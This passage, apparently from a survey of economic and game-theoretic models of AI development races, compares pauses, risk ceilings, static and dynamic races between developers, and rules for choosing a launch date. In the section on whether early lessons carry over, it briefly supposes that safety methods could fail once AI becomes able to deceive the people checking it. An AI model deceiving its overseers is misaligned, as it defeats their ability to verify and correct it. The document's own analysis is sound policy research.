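| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling, with the company slowing only when it reaches it | 65% | over 99% |
| Only older AI allowed in AI research | 68% | 87% |

The ceiling performs badly here, although the forecasters liked it best. Under the assumed productivity, the company continues at full speed for about 13 months and slows down only once it has a dangerous model. If research is weak, the company learns little during the months it then spends with that model, and a lower hazard that lasts longer can add up to more risk. A company that does its learning first can satisfy the same ceiling with a risk of 2%, so the danger depends heavily on how a company complies. The ceiling alone guarantees very little, since a hazard that stayed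 at 0.0492 for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe.

Early months are worth more in the model for a simple reason. At full speed, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard, per month of pause, by

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model the company already has. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. As development continues, less hazard lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

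### Whether early lessons carry over

Like Carlsmith, the AI Futures Project argues for the opposite timing, with most of the slowdown coming late, when AI is most useful for safety work. Gan tests this by letting research productivity triple over the takeoff, and the best time to start a year's pause is still the very beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best start moves to month 2, with almost no gain. Waiting helps noticeably only when both are true. The best start is then month 9, and the pause leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

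Poor transfer damages the promises themselves much more. If half of the knowledge is lost by the end, learning first and replaying requires research to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes, up from 0.69. A government that could rely on research being only as productive as Gan assumes could then not use this policy.

The loss might also be sudden. One reason to expect this is Hubinger's view that researchers have mostly not met the hard parts of alignment. Methods developed on the Automated Coder might work until AI became able to deceive the people checking it, and then fail. In the case with a productivity of 0.69, the final model's hazard would be seven times the ceiling if the first year's lessons gave no protection against it.

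### After the takeoff

Gan stops counting danger once AI surpasses top experts, assuming that such AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. But AI can improve beyond that level. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters behind the worked example don't seem to think the danger ends with the takeoff. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for international cooperation, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan has the United States and China stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and wait five years before going on. There would be little reason for this pause if the danger were already over.

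If the 75% covers only the takeoff, and the company then keeps using the final model and returns to its usual safety spending, the hazard from that model would continue after the takeoff but fade as knowledge grows. The risk under learn-then-replay would rise from 8% to about 39% at a research productivity of 0.69, and from 2% to about 5% if research is as productive as assumed. Neither estimate includes the danger of building anything more powerful.

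### Whether the company would comply

Gan assumes that the company follows the rule. Under the stricter version of learn-then-replay, it would serve no customers for two and a half years while paying for compute that doubles every six months. Investors might refuse to fund that, and if compute stopped growing, the replay would no longer take only a small share of the company's compute. The AI Futures Project wanted a minimum share for customers partly so that companies could keep earning money.

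An inspector would also have to tell safety research from capability research. The forecasters think this will be very hard, because most projects will mix the two. They propose making companies publish their safety work, so that any company that used this work to advance capabilities would also help its competitors. They recognise that companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful.

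Even honest safety research can make AI more capable. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety advances capabilities as much as using another 5% for capabilities directly. At that rate, putting all compute into safety would leave capability research running at about 63% of its usual speed. The company's year of learning would not be much of a pause, because by the end of it the company would have the AI it would otherwise have built in about eight months.

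A ceiling requires assessors to judge the hazard itself, and companies would press them to report a low hazard. The forecasters also worry that a government could use such judgments to punish a company it disliked. Minimum compute shares are easier to check and harder to abuse.

So far American companies have accepted only voluntary commitments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's version of the model with competing companies, each company would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge to slow down.

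A monthly ceiling could increase the danger to the world even if every American company complied. When Gan adds a foreign rival that keeps racing, the ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the global risk. The leader slows down late in the takeoff, which gives the rival time to catch up and build highly capable AI with, in the model, much less safety knowledge.

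## The static race between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety competing developers would give up to get ahead. The race they modeled is static, meaning that each team chooses once, at the same time as the others. Several later models build on the paper, which was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. The losing teams can't cause a disaster.

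A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which closes the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of it if μ is 10.

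### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains es each time the cut turns a loss into a win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

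ε × es/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

### When teams learn their own strength, or everyone's

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium the most capable team always wins, so a team's chance of winning is (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all its rivals are weaker. A small cut in safety raises that chance by a larger proportion for a weak team than for a strong one. Weighing the gain against the added risk as before gives

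s(x) = x / [e(n − 1) + 1], up to a maximum of 1.

More capable teams therefore choose higher levels of safety. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses safety s = x/2. The stronger team's capability averages 2μ/3, so the winner's safety averages μ/3, provided μ is at most 2.

If every team can see every capability, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is tempting only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

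s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader is as careful as its lead allows. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of the available precautions and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
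|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because it makes every team act as if it had average prospects. With e at 1 and μ at 2, cutting safety isn't worthwhile for a team with an even chance of winning, but it is for a team that knows it is weak. Sometimes that team's rival is weaker still, so a reckless team wins. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut safety if their capabilities are close. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where people would be better off not knowing something.

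The difference in risk between private and public information grows as capability becomes more important. With private information, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows, whereas with public information a reckless team can win whenever the top two teams are close in capability. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% when each team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

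The paper's abstract claims in general that danger increases the more teams know. The third row of the table is an exception, and Armstrong and colleagues discuss such cases in the paper. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that can see its rival needs a lead of only 0.5 to choose complete safety, while a team that can't see its rival needs a capability of 1.5, which no team has if μ is 1. Later work still cites the general claim. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely.

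### Adding luck

The result also depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, every developer is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the race approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

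Part of the original result still holds: a race in which states know their own capabilities is never safer than one in which they know nothing. But a regulator can't take away a company's knowledge of its own capability, so the useful question is whether rivals should see each other's progress. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness lowers the risk if m is below about 6 and raises it if m is higher. When m is 6, a lead of half a point wins 95% of the time.

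Openness may do little harm even in a more decisive race. With the same enmity and μ, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had no predictable effect on who would finish first. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the American government was willing to spend heavily. If AI follows this pattern, disclosure rules would be most useful early in the race and could backfire near its end.

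Their best example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to catch up, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that a state may build faster when it thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence that such a state will take fewer precautions, because a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

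### Whether more teams mean more danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams raises the risk if teams know nothing or know everything. When e is 1 and μ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if they know nothing and from 42% to 67% if they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge.

Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams makes each one less careful at any given capability, but the best of five is more likely to be a strong, careful team than the best of two. With enmity at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. The risk at that point is only about 5%, so the exception matters little at that level of enmity.

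Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the worst case as long as no competitor values victory more than it fears a catastrophe. In the model, competitors choose how tightly to restrain a technology, and looser restraints make it more powerful. A catastrophe happens if the least restrained version crosses an unknown threshold, whether or not its developer is winning.

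The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a developer that makes its restraints looser than everyone else's raises the risk even if it loses. More competitors reduce its chance of winning through a small advantage without reducing the danger to itself.

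Extra competitors reduce the risk less than Polborn's formula implies. If the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and technology 5% stronger than a single rival's wins 81% of the time, the formula gives a 42% risk with two competitors and 32% with five. But the formula is based only on whether a competitor would gain by loosening its restraints very slightly. With five competitors, one of them would gain by loosening its restraints by about 6%, and that incentive disappears only when the risk rises to 38%. These figures are for the least risky equilibrium. For any number of competitors, there is another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

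In a newer model, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that competition does increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts spending towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

If there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe below the critical number of firms and increases it above that number. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when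 there are few firms.

These results don't give competition authorities a general rule about mergers. The case for fewer developers is strongest if the first powerful AI makes every other project irrelevant, and weaker if the losing developers' systems are dangerous too.

### Leaders and laggards

With public information, a tie is the most dangerous position in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a team with no lead takes no precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that this isn't always true when states learn more about a technology over time. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a more hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. If it catches up, it can compete with technology it understands better, and the shared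 risk falls.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that laggards are reckless, but the finding came from an exploratory analysis. Also, players in the experiment risked their own prospects, whereas in these models a disaster harms everyone.

### Reducing enmity

The finding that enmity is harmful holds up better under these changes than the findings about information, the number of developers or leads. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in the models of Armstrong and colleagues or Emery-Xu and colleagues, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it makes a capable laggard reckless. Enmity can be high because rivals hate each other or because the loser stands to lose a great deal.

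Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how companies could reduce the cost of losing. Under a Windfall Clause, developers promise to donate a share τ of any extremely large profits from AI. Let d be how bad a company considers the donation, on a scale from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

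(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If companies pledge half of the profits and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. For two companies with public capabilities and μ at 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 45%. Each company's expected payoff roughly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. Each would therefore gain by signing if the clause applied only once both had signed.

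The companies would also have to believe that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt any legal attempt to collect the money.

### Safety used and safety available

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model time. Only differences between scores matter, so lowering every team's capability by the same amount would change nothing, and the model can't be used to estimate the effect of a five-year delay. It also leaves out the accumulation of alignment research and the amount needed to solve the problem. Any team can reach complete safety by giving up one point of its score, which amounts to assuming that alignment is already solved and developers only have to accept a lower score to use the solution.

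The model therefore can't include a distribution of capability arrival times. It explains how much of the available safety the winner uses, while the models based on a research stock estimate whether enough safety is available.

A simple calculation can add alignment progress to the static race model. Let Q be the probability that researchers have solved alignment when dangerous AI arrives, and assume that disaster is certain if they haven't. If all teams agree on Q, it multiplies every payoff in the race by the same amount, so their choices don't change. The chance of avoiding disaster is then Q times the winner's average safety.

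Under the WIDE difficulty distribution, Q is 36% if AI arrives in ten years. With two teams, public capabilities, and e and μ both at 1, the winner's average safety is one third, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 12%. Doubling the research stock would raise it to about 15%. The Windfall Clause in the example above would raise it to about 20% without more research.

That comparison depends on invented inputs and the assumption that research doesn't make precautions easier to take or AI more powerful. It still shows that the value of alignment research depends on how much of it the winning developer uses.

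The model leaves out some reasons for caution, such as the risk that a company loses customers after an accident. Teams also can't wait, watch their rivals or refuse to build. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that questions of observability and coordination over time don't arise in a static race. By contrast, the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause and respond to each other's progress.

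## Races in which developers can slow down or stop

In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of developers that watch each other and can change course during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in the institutions that oversee AI, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. This is close to Carlsmith's toy model with a second developer added. The arrival date depends on how fast the firms choose to go.

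### When firms prefer to wait for safety

The unit of capability is one year of development at full speed. A year of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and a year of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms are assumed to start with equal capability, exactly at the safety threshold.

They could pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. Each firm's profits then grow at g(α − β) a year without any risk. If the firms discount future profits at a rate r, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

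1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If both firms race instead, profits grow at the full α − β. But a constant hazard λ could end them at any moment, which lowers their value just as a higher discount rate would. Each dollar is then worth

1 / [r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing. If α − β is 0.1 and g is 0.5, racing makes profits grow 10% a year instead of 5%, so the firms prefer to pace if the hazard is at least 0.05 a year. At that hazard, ten years of racing would have a 39% chance of causing disaster. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits, and it would be lower if they also cared about the rest of society.

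### What each firm expects of the other

Neither firm can bring about joint pacing just by preferring it, because neither controls its rival. The table shows possible outcomes when α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, but not pacing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing |

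Below 0.05, a firm that races is sure of at least the joint racing payoff. The more capable firm alone determines the hazard, so a slower rival raises the racer's profits without reducing the danger. Fudenberg and Koh rule out every other kind of restraint, such as taking turns, only if firms are impatient enough, which in this example would mean discounting future profits at more than 125% a year.

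The upper boundary is (1 − g)α. It comes from the choice facing a firm that is at the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing down, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so β does not affect the boundary. Above the boundary of 0.15, the leader is better off slowing down even if the rival never does.

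In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but one that slows down alone gets only a short safe period and loses its lead. Slowing down alone can be only slightly worse than racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival will race regardless gets 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by first letting the rival catch up. The firms can sustain pacing in this range if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach.

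Pacing is also harder to begin once capability is well above the threshold, because the firms have to pause while the hazard continues. With a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 15%, two firms that are level in the race would wait up to about 3.2 years for safety to catch up, but would keep racing if it needed longer.

Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first boundary from 0.05 to 0.02 and the second from 0.15 to 0.06, because firms give up less by waiting. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, developers respond to better safety technology by spending less on safety.

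The model's weakest assumption is that everyone knows where the threshold is, which lets firms follow it exactly and face no risk. In reality, nobody knows how much research is enough, as the research-stock models assume. Firms would therefore need a safety margin, and each would have a reason to argue for a small one. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they never have to decide who pays for the research.

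### Secret progress

A rival can respond to a breach only after noticing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which each firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly races for L years builds a lead of (1 − g)L years of development and keeps it even if its rival then starts racing too.

Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the numbers above, the longest tolerable lag is about six months if the hazard is 0.055 a year, one year if it is 0.06, and nearly six years if it is 0.1. A lag of a few months would therefore ruin cooperation only if pacing was barely worthwhile without it. But nobody can measure the hazard to within half a percentage point, so firms still have reason to shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies to track unreleased models.

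*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that full speed never changes, so the tolerable lag is the same every year. Gan drops that assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a pause between countries. A lagging country advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying yields less as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so with each month a cheating country would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, countries can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9.

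### Stopping for good

The model in *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, has no safety research. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The hazard never falls as technology advances, but it comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and profits work as before, both stop when the hazard reaches α. Beyond that point, a firm left alone in the race would also want to stop, so a firm that stops knows its rival will too. Two firms acting together would stop earlier, at a hazard of α − β, because neither would count profits taken from the other as a gain.

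If the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and doubles annually, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, cooperating firms would stop after one year, having run a 7% risk of disaster. Competing firms would stop after 2.6 years, having run a 30% risk. Competition therefore more than quadruples the risk in this example, even though the firms have perfect information.

Slow detection can make endless racing an equilibrium, with disaster certain in the end. If a firm stops and its rival takes too long to notice, the firm loses profits while the danger continues. There is still another equilibrium in which both firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. The hazard rate in that example is 1 per year, so a race would usually end in disaster long before then. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends the race, although each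 firm may hold out for a while in the hope of stopping second.

Distrust is more harmful because it can make endless racing the only equilibrium. This can happen when each firm fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the same example, if detection takes a month on average, rational firms race forever when they believe the chance that their rival is rational is below about 5%. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, that threshold rises to about 14%. Such extreme distrust seems unlikely between two profit-seeking companies, though governments have sometimes thought almost as badly of their enemies.

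Improvements in monitoring can at first make it harder for firms to stop. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep racing until it has that confirmation. When the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%, endless racing is the only outcome if detection takes between roughly seven months and 2.3 years on average, but the firms can stop if detection is slower or faster than that. An agreement between very distrustful rivals would therefore need fast monitoring from the start.

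The results also change if a dangerous system stays dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then hold back because of how quickly the hazard grows, not how high it is. If the hazard is severe but doesn't grow as technology advances, stopping doesn't reduce it, so firms may as well continue. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that already face severe danger have little future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing systems also remain dangerous, but a pause still helps because the safety threshold eventually catches up with them.

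### Three laboratories and a prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competition to the takeoff model. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, and keeps that share for the whole takeoff. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, one wins a prize worth half the industry's value. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

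To see why they race, consider one more month of delay. Under a common rule, all three arrive a month later, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the only cost is a month's discounting, 0.25%. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory that delays alone makes only its own systems safer, which removes a third of that hazard, and it also loses ground in the contest. With N laboratories, prize share π and contest sensitivity κ, it accepts the delay only if the same delay by everyone would reduce cumulative hazard by

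N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.083,

or 33 times as much.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts the harm to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
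| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a halt at first. But compute doubles every six months, so by month 69 even 0.06% of a laboratory's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first count the harm to their rivals, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan's average of the two shares is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%.

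Gan chose the contest's sensitivity so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The 18 months is therefore an input, and the percentages don't measure how competitive the real industry is. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on a rule that maximises the laboratories' own expected profits and ignores everyone else's losses.

If one laboratory alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding every laboratory achieves.

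Requiring more safety research also leaves the risk high if laboratories keep racing. If every laboratory must devote 25% of its compute to safety, racing laboratories put the other 75% into capabilities, and the risk falls only to 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4%. Gan concludes that the safety audits in the White House accord could reduce the danger but wouldn't slow the race.

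The 54% estimate is probably too pessimistic. Laboratories in the model can take all their compute away from customers at no cost because revenue during the takeoff doesn't count, whereas real companies need that revenue to pay for chips. The 47% estimate for a one-year delay is also high because safety research stays at 5% of compute. In Gan's single-company model, the learn-then-replay policy left a risk of 2% with the same delay.

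Increasing the number of competing laboratories from two to four would shorten the race from 28 months to less than 15 and raise the risk from 53% to 81%. Gan finds one alternative to a binding rule, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability discoveries immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's systems, so the race would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

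### The suicide region

The bleakest result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan. Two players have to decide when to launch AGI. The chance q that it is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is aligned, the first to launch gets a prize V. If not, both suffer a loss D. Launching costs I. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

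- for the leader, qV − (1 − q)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − q)D.

A player prefers to lead whenever qV is greater than I. The loss D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so it doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose the chance of alignment is 50%, the prize is 50, the loss is 100 and launching costs 1. The leader expects −26 and the follower −50, so both players want to launch first, even though launching makes them worse off than if AGI had never existed. With a loss of 1,000, the leader expects −476 and the follower −500, so leading is still better by 24. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With a loss of 100 it runs from 2 to 102, and a larger loss makes it wider.

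A player that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 55% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 45% chance, a loss of 100 from misalignment adds 10 to the value of going first, and a loss of 1,000 adds 100. Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would therefore not stop the race and might speed it up, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

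The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival immediately launches an equally risky system. Waiting then protects nobody and gives researchers no extra time. If both players held back, neither would suffer the loss and q would keep rising, so the size of D would matter again. Tan acknowledges this contrast with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and a high enough cost of misalignment can make mutual restraint stable. In Tan's model, each side already assumes that the other will accelerate.

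Tan proposes changing the payoffs with liability or prize-sharing. To make the leader as cautious as society would want, liability would have to equal 2D, which no company could pay if D is the cost of a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize is more practical in theory, but in the example the follower would need 49.5% of it. Monitoring helps while both sides are far from launching, since neither has to fear a surprise launch. When launch is near, it could prompt a side that sees itself losing to launch early.

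### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the race to superintelligence. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the paper's model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. In the harshest version, a state gets 0 if its rival wins safely.

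"Pausing" here means working slowly and with complete safety, since one of the states still wins if both pause. Racing makes up for a deficit of 0.15 in capability, and a parameter σ sets how much luck affects the result. With equal states and σ at 0.1, the model gives three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
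- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A catastrophe only 1.6 times as bad as victory is good can therefore make a mutual pause stable, if the states trust each other. Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in the race, and with σ at 0.2 the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper interprets σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations someone always builds it, so σ is better understood as uncertainty about who will win.

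When states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which the paper calls "subversion". If one state leads by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses anyway and the laggard races, so persuading the leader to pause would not be enough to secure a moratorium.

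The paper argues that states increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and AI development has accelerated since then. The evidence shows growing concern but can't establish whether any government's C is above 1.6.

### Why the models disagree

The models give different answers largely because they make different assumptions about a developer that holds back alone.

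| Model | Effect of one developer's restraint on the risk | Whether a rival can respond during the race |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | None if the firms are level; a leader avoids the risk until its rival catches up | Yes, by changing speed |
| *Racing to Ruin* | The danger ends once the rival notices and stops too | Yes, by stopping for good |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Falls from 75% to 57% | No, speeds are fixed in advance |
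| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | None, because the rival launches instead | No, the first launch ends the game |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Falls from 15% to 12% between equal states when σ is 0.1 | No, each state chooses once |

A worse catastrophe deters a player only if the player's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time, and because those wins are safe, pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. That reduction is small, but it justifies pausing if the loss from catastrophe, C, is large enough. In Tan's model, a player's restraint doesn't reduce the risk at all, so multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change what the players do.

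Gan expects a voluntary pledge to fail, while Fudenberg and Koh think one could last, because their models differ on whether laboratories can respond to a breach. Gan's laboratories commit to a speed for the whole takeoff, so a laboratory that breaks its promise never faces retaliation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival starts racing as soon as it discovers the breach, and this threat can keep both firms from breaking the pledge. The assumption that rivals can respond seems more realistic than Gan's for American companies that can inspect one another's unreleased models. It is less realistic for rival governments that hide their best systems, or for a takeoff so fast that a few months of cheating would decide the outcome.

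## Choosing the launch date when waiting has a cost

While a launch is delayed, people go on dying of diseases that a successful AI might have cured, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation. Most of the models so far treat extra time for safety research as a pure gain, and the question is whether developers can get it. In the models below, a decision-maker controls the launch date and has to weigh the danger of launching against the danger of waiting.

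### The launch rule

The simplest version is a 2021 model that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits to Binder. Each year humanity has a chance m of going extinct from causes other than AI. Launching superintelligence at time t causes extinction with probability P(t). If the launch succeeds, it ends the other dangers for good. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

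e^(−mt) × [1 − P(t)].

Another year of waiting lowers P, but it also brings a chance m of extinction. That extinction costs humanity a success it would have had with probability 1 − P. Waiting therefore pays as long as P falls by more than m × (1 − P) a year. If safety research reduces P at a proportional rate k, the yearly fall is kP, and the best moment to launch is when kP = m(1 − P), or

P = m / (m + k).

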